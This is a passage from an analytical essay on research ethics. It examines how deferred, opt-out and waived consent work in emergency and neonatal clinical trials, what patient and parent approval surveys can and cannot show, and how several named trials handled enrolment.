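Later approval may also be evidence that a patient would have agreed if someone had been able to ask her. Simmons would call this implied consent, which gives a reason to enrol similar patients but is not permission. Treating her approval as evidence assumes that nothing since her enrolment has distorted her view of it.

Suppose investigators test a drug in people with severe head injuries, and the drug leaves survivors calmer and more trusting. Patients are assigned at random, so about the same share of each group, say 70%, would have agreed to take part beforehand. Afterwards, 70% of the control group approve of their enrolment, compared with 95% of those who had the drug. The extra 25 points come from the drug's effect on patients' judgment. If a drug made everyone who took it glad to have taken it, their approval would not be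 evidence of what they had wanted before.

Investigators can look for signs that a treatment altered patients' judgment by comparing approval between the groups. A gap would not prove that it had, since a treatment that works better also leaves more people grateful. Whatever caused the gap, the approval rate in at least one group would differ from the rate those patients would have given beforehand. The comparison can't detect changes that the illness causes in both groups.

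INCEPTION, a Dutch trial in people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, compared ordinary resuscitation with connecting the patient to a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs. Eussen and colleagues found no difference in approval between the groups, but with 17 respondents in one group and 15 in the other, they could have detected only a very large difference.

A defender might reply that once a patient has changed, we can only ask her as she is now. Her view should decide what happens next to her and her data. But it is less clear why it should settle whether doctors respected her as she was before, especially if she had always refused to take part in research. Her approval is better evidence that they did when it rests on something she already cared about, as it might if she had given blood for years.

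Sometimes the later judgment is the better one. A father whose child was in CATCH told interviewers that he would have refused any trial if staff had asked during the child's admission. *Views on consent approaches used in emergency and critical care research* (Mahon, Hays and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of relatives who were asked to consent for a critically ill family member. Of those who declined, 67% said they were too worried to consider research, and 29% would have agreed if asked later. When a patient who would have refused at first approves later, her approval alone does not show whether she has had time to think or whether the treatment or the illness has changed her.

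Patients who would have refused and still object are the clearest problem for the argument, since other patients' gratitude does not answer their objection. A patient who would have refused but is now glad is a harder case. If doctors transfuse a Jehovah's Witness despite her refusal, and she later leaves the faith and thanks them, they still overrode her decision. Investigators in an emergency trial usually do not know of any refusal, so they have not wronged their patients in that way, but a patient's later thanks do not mean that she made the decision to enroll.

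CATCH gives a rough idea of how many people are in this position, because staff asked some parents for consent before planned surgery and others after an emergency. CONNECT, the study from which the interviews come, also sent parents a questionnaire. Among those who returned it, 16 of the 118 asked beforehand had refused CATCH (14%), compared with 8 of the 157 asked afterwards (5%). If the two groups were otherwise alike, about nine in every 100 emergency families agreed afterwards to something they would have declined beforehand. However, planned surgery is a different experience from an emergency, and few parents who refused CATCH returned the questionnaire. Parents may also have agreed more readily afterwards because there was less left to refuse.

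### How many people approve

Mahon and colleagues reviewed 145 studies from 26 countries, published between 1996 and July 2024, of which 30 dealt with deferred consent. Between 61% and 100% of patients enrolled this way, and their relatives, found it acceptable, except in one stroke trial. Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022), in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, reviewed 27 studies in adults and found approval of 50 to 95.6% in the studies with favourable results. They think differences in how investigators worded the question may explain some of that range. Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues (2018), in *A comprehensive systematic review of stakeholder attitudes*, found general support in 13 studies of emergency research in children, provided that investigators limit the risk and tell parents as soon as possible.

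PAMPer, an American trial, tested plasma, the liquid part of blood, in badly bleeding patients in air ambulances. It ran under the exception from informed consent, and investigators later asked patients or relatives for consent to continue. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, telephoned patients enrolled at the Pittsburgh site, and the relatives who had signed for them, a median of three and a half years later. Of the 93 who answered, 90.3% were glad about the enrolment, 88.2% agreed with the lack of prior consent in their own case, and 81.7% agreed with it for the trial as a whole.

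In INCEPTION, 26 of the 32 (81.3%) patients and relatives who returned a questionnaire thought that enrolling the patient under deferred consent had been appropriate, and three disagreed. Even if the 32 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 91%. Eussen and colleagues expected bereaved relatives to be more critical than survivors, but found no sign that they were.

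Approval was equally high in CONNECT, where 93% of the 156 emergency parents who answered the question were satisfied with the consent process and none were dissatisfied. But in interviews, about half the parents described surprise or unease at the idea of staff asking for consent afterwards. One mother whose child had planned surgery said it "takes away your power as a parent to make that decision". Most of the unease faded once somebody explained why staff could not have asked sooner. The parents had not told the research staff about their unease, and the staff remembered families as receptive, so staff impressions are not a reliable guide to how families first react.

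### What raises and lowers approval

Approval of hypothetical trials falls as the risk rises. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of respondents would accept enrolment in an emergency trial with minimal risk, and 67% in one with moderate risk. In real trials, approval does not follow risk as consistently.

| Trial | What it tested | View of enrolment without prior consent | People who answered |
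|---|---|---|---|
| NICE-SUGAR | Two blood-sugar targets | 95.6% accepted it | 210 |
| PAMPer | Plasma in air ambulances | 88.2% accepted it | 93 |
| INCEPTION | Heart-lung support during resuscitation | 81.3% accepted it | 32 |
| Microbiome study | Nothing; a minimal-risk study of patients' microbes | 73% accepted it | 135 |
| ESCAPE | Removing the clot that caused a stroke | 78% opposed it | 27 to 33 |

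Respondents in INCEPTION, which tested a highly invasive treatment, were more favourable than those in a study that carried almost no risk. The questions differed between surveys, and the smaller samples give imprecise estimates, but Eussen and colleagues plausibly suggest that patients and relatives may see little to lose because most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die under standard care. Fitzpatrick and colleagues also found that people accept a risk more readily when no good treatment exists.

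Approval also depends partly on whether people expect the study to benefit the patient. In *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research* (2022), a South African survey, 69% of respondents agreed that investigators could enrol patients without permission if the study offered the patient a direct benefit, but fewer than half agreed if it could help only future patients. Most CONNECT parents accepted deferred consent because hospitals already used all three catheters, and many said they would worry about a trial of a new drug.

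Some of this support rests on the mistaken belief that doctors running a trial choose each treatment solely for the patient's benefit. Fitzpatrick and colleagues quote the view that "whatever the doctors have done, they've done for my benefit", and report that patients became less favourable when investigators spelled out randomisation. In the PAMPer survey, 79.6% of respondents thought that doctors who do research care only about what is best for each patient. Only 43.0% agreed with randomisation, even after hearing that plasma had saved lives. Many respondents seem to have approved of the treatment but not the experiment.

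The ESCAPE result complicates this explanation. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the strong opposition to the risk of the procedure. Eussen and colleagues cite later interviews in which 87% of participants found deferred consent acceptable in stroke trials. The investigators who ran those interviews attributed the earlier disapproval to a poor understanding of randomisation. So a better explanation of chance allocation might raise approval in one trial and lower it in another, because some patients wrongly believe that the doctors chose the best treatment for them, while others wrongly believe that the doctors knew which was best and left it to chance anyway.

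The trial's result also changes people's minds. Campwala and colleagues first asked their questions without mentioning the result. They then told respondents the actual result, that deaths were 9.8 percentage points lower with plasma, and finally asked them to imagine that plasma had made no difference or had done harm.

| | Before hearing the result | After hearing the true result | Imagining no benefit or harm |
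|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with their own enrolment without consent | 88.2% | 94.6% | 79.6% |
| Agreed with it for the trial as a whole | 81.7% | 84.9% | 72.0% |

Nobody knew the result when the helicopter crews enrolled these patients, so it cannot bear on whether enrolling them was respectful at the time. Yet the respondents seem to have based their answers partly on how things turned out. The result may have influenced them more than the table suggests, because people who have just heard that a treatment saved lives may find it hard to imagine the opposite.

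A patient's recovery probably affects approval too, though the evidence conflicts. Campwala and colleagues cite one study in which people who had recovered well were more likely to agree with their enrolment, and a Finnish study in which patients' outcomes made no difference to relatives' views. Their own comparison included only nine relatives of patients who had died.

People also judge the general idea more harshly than their own case. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* (Gobat, Gal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier review of 52 papers, found that people's views of the concept did not match their views of the experience. In PAMPer, more people agreed with their own enrolment than with the method. Respondents may be reluctant to speak for strangers, as Campwala and colleagues suggest, or they may want to believe that what happened to them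 was all right.

### Who does not answer

Every approval rate leaves out patients who died, unless a relative answers for them. Of the 88 patients enrolled at the seven INCEPTION hospitals that joined the survey, nine answered for themselves and 57 had died before anyone could obtain consent. Eussen and colleagues had to approach the families of those 57 through the patients' general practitioners, and reached only eight. The survey therefore has the least information about the families with the most reason for anger or regret.

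Relatives also don't always know what a patient thinks. Mahon and colleagues cite studies of hypothetical critical-care research in which relatives and patients made different decisions in 16 to 42% of cases. Campwala and colleagues suggest that relatives may be excellent proxies, because patients and relatives gave similar answers as groups. But even if 88% of each group approve, up to 24% of patients could disagree with their own relative. Both the patient and a relative gave interviews in 23 cases, and comparing the answers within those pairs would have tested the claim better.

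People who refuse research are mostly missing from these studies, as they are from the surveys on opt-out. In CONNECT, 275 of 774 eligible parents answered, and only eight had refused CATCH after an emergency. Campwala and colleagues report response rates for PAMPer of 25.9% among patients and 43.5% among relatives. Thirty-two people declined the interview outright, and seven found the patient's death too painful to discuss.

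The effect on the results depends on how much more likely satisfied people are to answer. In PAMPer, 82 people agreed with their own enrolment and 11 did not. If people who approved were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true odds of approval would be 41 to 11, half the observed odds.

| How much likelier people who approved were to answer | Approval among everyone |
|---|---|
| No likelier | 88% |
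| Twice as likely | 79% |
| Three times as likely | 71% |
| Five times as likely | 60% |

The last row seems too pessimistic, since many people were missing only because the hospital had lost touch with them, which may have little to do with their opinions. A true figure between 70% and 88% would still be a large majority. The result of the smaller INCEPTION survey is much less certain. Of 105 possible respondents, 26 are known to approve and 73 did not answer, so approval in the whole group could have been anywhere from 25% to 94%.

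These problems are common. Mahon and colleagues judged the risk of bias from non-response high in 26% of the quantitative studies and unclear in another 25%. Fewer than half gave a non-response rate, and none tried to correct for non-response. Most studies either included only English speakers or gave no information about interpreters.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. In one American epilepsy trial, 36% of Black participants disagreed with enrolment without prior consent, compared with 23% of white participants, though the margins of error overlapped. Other studies found no such difference. PAMPer's survey could not have detected one, since 82 of its 93 respondents were white and one was Black.

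### Acceptable is not the same as chosen

People may find a practice acceptable and still want to decide for themselves. Mahon and colleagues describe an American trial in which investigators trained residents of whole buildings to respond to cardiac arrests. Many residents told interviewers that they strongly opposed waiving consent, although they strongly supported the trial, which was using a waiver. In the reviewed studies, people also tended to prefer that researchers seek consent from a relative beforehand, where one was available, rather than from anyone afterwards.

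CONNECT asked parents whether they agreed with the statement "I made this decision". Among emergency parents, 68% strongly agreed, compared with 59% of those whom staff had asked before surgery. The difference may be due to chance, but it is still odd that emergency parents felt at least as much in charge, since they could not choose whether their child had a trial catheter. They were probably thinking of the decision that staff did ask them to make, about data and follow-up. Their answers are good evidence that nobody pressed them over that decision, but not that they had a say in the use of the catheter.

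Many people who approve do not know or remember what they are approving of. One bereaved mother had agreed to CATCH within about ten minutes, partly because she wrongly thought it involved no blood tests. During the CONNECT interview, she was shocked to learn that her son had been in the trial before anyone asked her, and she wondered what staff would have done if she had said no. Yet she thought it better to ask parents later than at the height of the emergency. A table of results would list her as satisfied and omit these reactions.

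In PAMPer, 45 of the 93 respondents did not remember the enrolment, so nearly half were judging an event that the interviewer had just described to them. Recall was better in INCEPTION, where 25 of 32 people remembered hearing about the trial in conversation, 19 remembered written information, and seven said they had not been aware of it. One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses that last figure, apparently by mistake. Only 18 felt they had understood the conversation well. One widow wrote that staff had told her, but it "didn't really register" because her husband had already died. Some respondents valued a later talk with doctors more, and Eussen and colleagues recommend offering one once the first distress has eased.

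People who did not want to be in PAMPer could have requested an opt-out bracelet before it began. Campwala and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would have used one, a question closer to choice than to satisfaction. None of the 93 respondents had known about the bracelets, and eight (8.6%) said they would have used one. The published figures do not show whether any of those eight were among the 84 who were glad about the enrolment.

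## How do opt-out and deferred consent work for newborn babies?

A newborn baby has no prior views about research, as an adult might, so the parents have to decide. Investigators often need their decision within hours of the birth, when the baby may be critically ill and the mother may be in pain, sedated or still in another hospital. A form signed under those conditions is weak evidence of an informed choice, so some neonatal investigators have used opt-out enrolment or deferred consent.

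### Why the decision belongs to the parents

A consultee for an unconscious adult reports what the patient would have wanted. *Considerations for Informed Consent in Clinical Trials Involving Neonates* points out that a parent cannot do this for a newborn, because nobody can know or presume the baby's wishes. The reason for asking parents may instead be respect for their authority and for how a family makes decisions. American regulations accordingly refer to parents' "permission" for research on a child.

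This also affects the value of later approval. An adult who approves of her own enrolment afterwards gives some imperfect evidence of what she would have chosen, but a mother's later approval of her baby's enrolment shows at most what the mother would have chosen. If investigators ask the mother because the decision is hers, enrolling the baby first takes part of that decision away from her, even if the baby is not harmed.

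Parents and doctors disagree about much in neonatal research, but *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a review of empirical studies, reports almost universal agreement that parents should be able to give or decline consent. The reviewers found both the existing consent procedures and the proposed alternatives unsatisfactory.

*Facilitators and barriers in obtaining informed consent for neonatal research* (Storm, Stolk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of parents' real decisions, excluding surveys about hypothetical trials. The most often reported personal barriers were fear and distress. Some parents had too little time, had to answer while the other parent was away, or had already heard about too many other studies. Parents who agreed often wanted to help other babies, but they mentioned a direct benefit to their own child at least as often. A trial comparing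 two routine ways of feeding a baby offers no such benefit, so a parent who agrees for that reason has probably misunderstood the trial.

McLeish, Alderdice and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* that some parents who had given written consent in earlier neonatal trials did not remember doing so.

### How staff turned an opt-out into an opt-in

Very premature babies often need red blood cell transfusions, and observational data suggest that stopping milk feeds around a transfusion may lower the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. Some English neonatal units stop feeds and others continue them. In the WHEAT pilot trial, 11 units randomised babies born before 30 weeks of pregnancy to one practice or the other.

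Investigators developed the enrolment procedure with parents. A member of staff would approach the family, usually within 48 hours of the baby's admission, give them a two-page leaflet and explain the trial aloud, including that all eligible babies were in it unless their parents opted out. Parents could opt out at any time by telling any member of staff. Staff would note in the baby's electronic record that the parents had received the information and had not objected, and nobody would sign anything.

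McLeish and colleagues interviewed 11 parents and ten health professionals about how this had worked. Ten parents said staff had asked them for a yes or a no, and the other could not remember any discussion of WHEAT. Many of the staff had in effect replaced the opt-out with a spoken opt-in, explaining the trial and coming back later for an answer. One said this sometimes felt like harassing the parents.

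Their reasons were mostly practical. The electronic record prompted staff to confirm that they had consent, which they were unwilling to do when parents had only stayed silent. Some had missed the training because of staff turnover, and others had attended but still felt unable to explain an opt-out. One thought it wrong to go ahead without parents' explicit agreement. A consultant said that going back to ask families whether they want to opt out "sounds very much like, 'Do you want to opt in?'"

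Staff could avoid this only by not going back to the parents, but then they would be counting silence as agreement from parents who might not have understood anything they were told. The staff's improvised version better met Simmons's conditions for reading silence as agreement. But it made parents choose, and some had valued not having to.

The interviews contain little evidence about opt-out, because 10 of the 11 families had answered a direct question about enrolment. Parents who had understood that enrolment was supposed to be the default did not think it took away their right to decide, but almost none of them had gone through that procedure. The protocol for a later and much larger trial, *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care* (Nuthall, Rodriquez and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless describes the interviewees as 11 families "who experienced opt-out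 consent".

No parent mentioned necrotising enterocolitis in the interviews, although the leaflet named it as the disease under study. Parents worried instead about hunger and weight, which is understandable when a baby weighed a pound at birth. Most had a general sense that the trial was meant to improve care and was perhaps not very important. One consultant did not believe feeding was connected with the disease, and found the uncertainty awkward to explain because a parent might think, "haven't they learned how to feed babies yet?"

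### Whose normal care?

According to staff, some parents declined WHEAT because they wanted normal care. Staff explained that continuing and stopping feeds during a transfusion are both normal in England, but these parents meant what was normal in their baby's unit. Their reasoning seems reasonable. In a unit that always continues feeds, a baby outside the trial would keep getting milk during a transfusion, while a baby in the trial has an even chance of going about 12 hours without it. Enrolment changes the care that this baby can expect, even if nobody knows whether the change is for better or worse. The usual claim that a patient could have received either treatment anyway is true for babies across the country, but not for a baby in a unit with a firm policy.

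However, doctors do not usually consult parents about such policies. A mother whose baby is outside the trial may never learn that a nearby hospital does the opposite, while mothers in WHEAT were at least told.

The promise that they could opt out at any time also encouraged some parents to agree at first and postpone the real decision until they knew whether the baby needed a transfusion, or which group the baby was in. One consultant told worried parents to wait and see, since a baby in the feeding group would be treated as usual anyway. This is kind to parents but can bias the trial. Suppose there are 500 babies in each group and stopping feeds makes no difference. The smallest tenth of the babies have a 12% risk of the disease, and the rest have a 5% risk. If the families of the smallest babies leave when assigned to stopped feeds but stay otherwise, the disease rate will be 5.7% in the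 group that kept feeding and 5.0% among those who remain in the other. Stopping feeds would seem to prevent about one case in eight.

In neoGASTRIC, the trial Nuthall and colleagues describe, staff guard against this by asking parents who reject the assigned routine whether data collection may continue. The PRESSURE investigators do much the same.

The WHEAT interviews were limited to 11 parents, all with babies in units that normally continued feeds. The ethics approval did not cover interviews with parents who had opted out, so their reasons are known only from staff.

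### What happened in neoGASTRIC

Many neonatal units regularly draw up the contents of a premature baby's stomach through the feeding tube to check how well the baby is coping with milk. Other units do not, and the neoGASTRIC trial compares the two approaches. Nuthall and colleagues set a target of 7,040 babies born before 34 weeks in Britain and Australia, and later decided to keep recruiting until 28 February 2026 even if they passed that target. Two parents of extremely premature babies and the charity Bliss helped develop the trial's opt-out process. According to the protocol, parents will almost always have at least 24 to 48 hours to object before randomisation.

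*Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* reports that parents opted out 152 of 2,043 babies (7.4%) in the trial's early stage. It also reports that only 18 of 85 parents who completed questionnaires at four British units (21%) had noticed a poster or banner about the trial, although the banners were more than 180 centimetres tall and stood in prominent places. If investigators had relied on posters and banners alone, and parents who noticed them were as likely to object as everyone else, only about 1.6% of families would have opted out.

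The conversations were therefore essential, but some came at very bad times. One mother was about 13 hours into labour and had had an epidural. Another was told about the trial soon after the birth, while still affected by gas and air. Parents approached this early said they remembered little of the conversation, while those approached a few days later remembered more and felt better about it. Of the 85 parents, 82% said the time had been convenient.

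The timing problem arises partly because babies can join the trial only until they have been taking more than 15 millilitres of milk per kilogram a day for over 24 hours. Very premature babies often need several days to reach that point. Babies born a little later reach it sooner, so staff have less time to speak to their mothers, who have only just given birth.

Staff also disagreed about what an opt-out was. One research nurse said she randomised a baby once she had given the parents the leaflet. She had checked the protocol because colleagues were unsure whether they had to inform parents first. A father asked why staff were explaining everything and checking that he was happy with it if the trial was opt-out. A mother whom staff approached straight after surgery thought she had opted in, because they had told her she must decide there and then. Another remembered that "the doctor was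 stood there waiting for us to give an answer".

Parents said it took some of the pressure off when staff told them about automatic enrolment without asking them to decide. But staff pressed other parents for an immediate answer, so they had to decide without enough time. For those parents, opt-out was worse than a properly timed request for consent would have been.

Parents who opted out cited the effect on their baby or the use of data, and none complained about automatic enrolment. Staff said a few parents had opted out because someone had approached them too early. In at least one case, the parents rejoined the trial after a clearer explanation. So some of the 7.4% probably reflects bad timing rather than a settled objection. However, only seven of the 85 parents had opted out, and all 15 parents interviewed had kept their babies in the trial.

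### One protocol, many ethics committees

The SafeBoosC-III trial tested whether monitoring the oxygen in an extremely premature baby's brain for the first three days would prevent deaths and severe brain injuries. Monitoring had to start within six hours of birth. The investigators let each hospital choose between prior informed consent, opt-out enrolment and deferred consent, and the protocol listed the advantages and drawbacks of each.

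*Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* (Vestager, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 61 of the trial's 70 centres. Most of them, 43, used only the usual method, prior consent. Seven used only deferred consent, and 11 combined methods, with opt-out among them at six centres. Ethics committees refused opt-out at another six.

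The committees responded very differently to the same trial. A Danish committee rejected deferred consent because the mother is always in the hospital, so the six-hour limit could not justify leaving her out. It added that opt-out is not legal in Denmark. A Greek committee also rejected deferred consent, because it thought the trial might change the course of a baby's illness and parents should agree beforehand, but it accepted opt-out. One Spanish committee wanted the investigators to insist on parents' consent, while the president of another thought the trial should have a waiver because the monitoring could count as routine practice.

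Swiss law does not allow opt-out in clinical trials either, but the investigators there found a compromise that the committee approved. They would contact parents before enrolment whenever possible. If they could not, and saw no obvious sign that the parents would object, they could randomise the baby, start monitoring and ask for consent as soon as possible.

The Danish committee's reasoning is persuasive when the mother is awake and able to talk, but a mother who is in the hospital may be in an operating theatre. Doctors in other centres reported having to exclude babies because an urgent delivery left no time for a conversation. If a mother is nearby and able to listen, the natural alternative to deferred consent is to tell her about the trial and let her refuse, but Danish law rules out this opt-out approach.

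Vestager and colleagues similarly argue that opt-out suits comparisons of practices already in common use and is better in principle than deferred consent, because parents get a say before anything happens. Yet only 16 of the 1,601 babies entered the trial by opt-out, compared with 504 by deferred consent. Vestager and colleagues also acknowledge that without a signed form, the only record is the doctor's own note, which does not prove that the parents understood they had a choice.

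Parents of 18 of the 504 babies (4%) refused consent when investigators asked them after enrolment. Vestager and colleagues compare this with the three of 1,082 families (0.3%) who withdrew consent they had given beforehand. The comparison is misleading because families who refused beforehand never entered the trial, so they are not among the 1,082. Still, the 18 families learned that doctors had enrolled their child in research they did not want, and the trial lost those babies' data.

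Even a firm refusal sometimes depended on the circumstances in which parents were asked. One couple refused when a duty doctor gave them basic information over a long weekend. They said staff had approached them about too many studies before the birth. Five days later, a colleague of the doctor explained the trial in detail away from the ward, and they agreed.

### Which babies prior consent leaves out

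HIPSTER, a trial of breathing support, offers rare evidence on how the consent procedure affects who takes part, because the investigators changed the procedure partway through. They compared nasal high flow, which delivers warmed gas through small prongs in the nose, with CPAP, which holds the baby's airways open with steady pressure. At first they required parents' consent before randomisation, but later they could also randomise a baby first and ask the parents for consent afterwards.

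| | Prior consent only | Retrospective consent allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible babies included | 111 of 220 (50%) | 171 of 209 (82%) |
| Mother had a full course of steroids before the birth | 78% | 61% |
| Mother had antibiotics during labour | 21% | 51% |
| Baby had CPAP before randomisation | 69% | 28% |
| High flow failed within 72 hours | 27% | 28% |
| CPAP failed within 72 hours | 26% | 15% |

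Doctors give steroids to a woman who is about to deliver early because they help the baby's lungs mature, and a full course takes about a day. Mothers who had a full course therefore had some warning of the birth, which would also have given staff time to explain a trial. Requiring prior consent seems to have favoured enrolling these babies over those who arrived suddenly. The drop in CPAP before randomisation probably means that babies no longer had to stay on it while staff looked for their parents.

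The results also seem to change. High flow and CPAP failed about equally often under prior consent, but high flow failed almost twice as often as CPAP once retrospective consent was possible. Chance could well explain this change, because a test of whether the comparison differed between the two periods was not significant (P = 0.20). Other aspects of care may also have changed over time. HIPSTER therefore gives much better evidence that the consent procedure changed the sample than that it changed the treatments' relative failure rates.

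*Partial waiver of consent to overcome translational science barriers* (Sharma, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arkansas study that shows why it matters which babies a study includes. The study compared readings from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, with blood tests in critically ill newborns of different skin tones. Manufacturers had not tested oximeters adequately on people with dark skin, and the readings may mislead doctors treating them. The researchers' hospital takes critically ill newborns from the whole state, and their mothers are often still in a maternity ward hours away. The blood tests came from an arterial line that usually stays in for only three or four days.

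For ten months the investigators asked for consent first. Their ethics board then let them collect data at once if they could not reach the parents, and ask for consent afterwards. The only research procedure was a one-second touch with a device that measures skin colour, and the other data came from ordinary care. They destroyed the data if parents refused or remained out of reach. Sharma and colleagues report that enrolment rose from 60% to 80.5% of the babies "approached". But "approached" first meant that someone had begun a conversation with a parent, and later that someone had collected data, so it is fairer to compare outcomes for every 100 eligible babies.

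| Of every 100 eligible babies | Prior consent | Delayed consent allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Never approached or studied | 45 | 18 |
| Approached or studied, but no consent | 22 | 16 |
| Enrolled | 33 | 66 |

In the first period, the requirement for prior consent excluded 121 of the 181 eligible babies. In 81 of those cases no one had approached the parents, for reasons such as the baby being too unstable, staff not reaching the parents in time, a language barrier or a custody dispute. The rule gave these parents no more control over research, since no one had offered them a choice. In the second period, investigators collected data on about one in six eligible babies without getting permission. That hardly matters when the intervention is a brief touch on the foot, but it would matter a great deal for a drug.

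The share of approached babies who were enrolled rose from 61% to 84% in white families and from 51% to 80% in Black families. The gap narrowed, but the numbers are too small to tell whether the new procedure caused this. Allowing hospitals to approach families after the birth also does not guarantee a representative sample. *Parental Perspectives on a Trial Using Waived Informed Consent at Birth* (Katheria, Schmolzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier trial by the same team in which some hospitals could do this, and those hospitals enrolled anywhere from 25% to 90% of eligible babies.

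### Two surveys with opposite messages

When a baby born at or near term did not breathe or move vigorously, staff in the MINVI trial either squeezed the blood in the umbilical cord towards the baby or clamped and cut the cord at once. Each hospital used one method for a year and then switched to the other. Ethics boards waived consent for the procedure because staff had only seconds to act, and investigators later asked parents for permission to collect data and follow the child. Investigators also put up notices in antenatal clinics and delivery rooms so that parents could opt out, though neoGASTRIC's experience with banners suggests that few would have noticed them.

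After the trial, Katheria and colleagues emailed a survey to 1,074 families at six centres, and 121 parents (11%) replied. Of these, 111 (92%) agreed that it had been acceptable to approach them after delivery, and 116 said they would be comfortable with a similar study for another child. *Waiver of Consent in a Trial Intervention Occurring at Birth* (Rich and Katheria, 2017) reports a less positive result from an earlier, smaller survey. In that survey, 34 of 49 parents (69%) reported positive feelings, and a third of the 49 said a doctor had discussed the study with them before the birth.

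Based on the MINVI survey alone, the share of parents who found the approach acceptable could be anywhere from 10% (111 of 1,074), if every parent who did not reply disagreed, to 99% (1,064 of 1,074), if they all agreed. Both extremes are very unlikely. For acceptance to fall below half, parents who found the approach acceptable would have to have been more than 11 times as likely to reply as the others. A majority probably did find it acceptable, though perhaps not as many as 92%.

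The question covered only whether it was acceptable to approach parents after delivery. A mother could welcome that timing and still object that doctors had already put her baby in a trial. Katheria and colleagues also wrote only to families who had agreed to data collection and whose babies had survived, and they sent the trial's results in the same email.

In a 2026 study, researchers interviewed 38 parents at six locations in the United States whose babies had recently been in intensive care. The researchers described hypothetical trials in which investigators asked for consent either before or after randomising the baby. Parents rated the trials without prior consent lower overall, and also lower for families' control, for decisions in line with their values, and for respect towards babies and families. Their acceptance depended heavily on whether they believed it was truly uncertain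 which treatment was better.

These findings can both be true, because parents may accept a procedure and still want more control than it gave them. The interviewed parents compared two procedures, and Kass and colleagues objected in their own work on consent that such comparisons tend to favour the familiar one. The MINVI parents knew only the procedure they had experienced. People imagining a trial can also picture a calm conversation beforehand, whereas the MINVI parents knew that their baby had needed help within seconds.

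Surveys of parents who have not been through such a trial tend to match the interviews. Katheria and colleagues cite an Irish survey in which 76% of parents opposed waiving consent and a Canadian one in which 93% opposed asking for consent afterwards. As in other emergency research, people seem to judge the idea more harshly than their own experience of it. Part of the reason may be that parents asked afterwards have less left to refuse. Storm and colleagues report that some parents in an Australian study agreed to deferred consent partly because their baby had already received the intervention. When a real trial enrolls babies without prior consent, investigators could learn more by asking every family, including those who refused, the interviewers' questions about control and respect.

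### Fair representation and parental control

The argument for asking for consent later, or not at all, is strongest where asking beforehand excludes many of the babies the research is meant to help. Sharma and colleagues cite a review that found neonatal trials enrolled only about 44% of eligible infants, and report that Black, Asian, Indigenous and Hispanic families are under-represented in trials in the United States. *A Narrative Review of the Rationale for Conducting Neonatal Emergency Studies*, of which Katheria is an author, calls waiver or deferred consent vital for some research at and around birth. If trials include mainly babies whose mothers had time to discuss the trial, doctors must guess how the treatment works in the others.

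Some babies, though, are missing from trials because nobody reached their parents, and others because their parents said no. Investigators can enroll the first group and ask for consent later without overriding anyone's decision, but enrolling the second would override the choice that consent exists to protect. A trial that includes 82% of eligible babies is no fairer than one that includes 70% if the extra babies are those whose parents refused. Investigators who appeal to fair representation should therefore report how many parents they never reached separately from how many declined.

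A mother who cannot be reached is more likely to lack a car or a reliable telephone, or to speak a language that nobody on the ward speaks. Requiring prior consent excludes her baby from the research, while a waiver includes the baby but leaves her without a say that better-off mothers might have had. An interpreter, a telephone call to her hospital or a later conversation would give her back some of that say. If investigators skip these steps to save money, the trial becomes more representative by giving mothers like her less say than others.

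How much control parents lose also depends on whether investigators could realistically have asked them first. Katheria and colleagues expected about 3% of babies born at term to need the kind of help that MINVI tested, so investigators would have had to speak to about 33 expectant mothers for each baby who qualified, and would have frightened many of them needlessly. In WHEAT, the baby was already in the unit and the next transfusion might be days away, so there was little excuse for not asking the parents first. Most SafeBoosC-III families were somewhere in between, which makes the Swiss compromise attractive, where doctors ask the parents who can be asked and defer consent only for the rest.

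That compromise relies on staff to judge which parents are able to talk, and Vestager and colleagues warn that such judgements can bias the sample. A doctor may spare a crying mother a conversation she would have wanted, or approach a father who seems calm but is in no state to decide. It would help to set the rule in advance, for example that staff must try to speak to a parent unless the mother is in theatre and nobody else is present, and to record the reason whenever staff do not try.

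Investigators also have to decide whether one parent can answer for both. One American review board in SafeBoosC-III required permission from only one parent, while another centre decided to enrol a baby only if both agreed. In neoGASTRIC, an objection from either parent keeps the baby out. An opt-out can therefore protect a reluctant father better than a consent form that only the mother has to sign, provided he knows about the trial.

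## Can people refuse in advance when a trial may reach anyone?

Neonatal investigators know which babies are in the unit and whose permission they need. Investigators testing a treatment for gunshot wounds cannot identify their patients in advance, because those patients are still unhurt and could be anyone in the city. Researchers who release mosquitoes in a neighbourhood expose whoever lives there. For the gunshot and mosquito trials, advance refusal works only if people hear of the trial in time and refusing protects them. Few people hear of American emergency trials, and refusing a mosquito release does little to prevent exposure to the mosquitoes.

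### The American exception for emergencies

After American regulators rejected deferred consent, FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) introduced an exception from informed consent, which it described as narrow. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics board may approve a trial without consent if patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, taking part may benefit the patient directly, and the trial could not practicably run otherwise. Patients must also be unable to consent, and their treatment must be too urgent to wait for consent from someone authorised to decide for them.

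Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify the likely patients in advance. This is easy to show for car crashes but more debatable for prolonged seizures, since many of those patients already have epilepsy and their doctors know it. Even so, *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) lists several seizure trials among the 41 that the FDA had allowed by 2017.

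Before a trial starts, the rule requires investigators to discuss it with representatives of the communities their patients will come from (community consultation), and the ethics board hears the response. Investigators must also publicly announce the trial, its risks and its expected benefits, and later publish the results (public disclosure). During the emergency, they must try to reach someone with legal authority to consent. If they can't, they must try to ask another relative whether he or she objects. They must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as possible afterwards, and either may then end the patient's participation.

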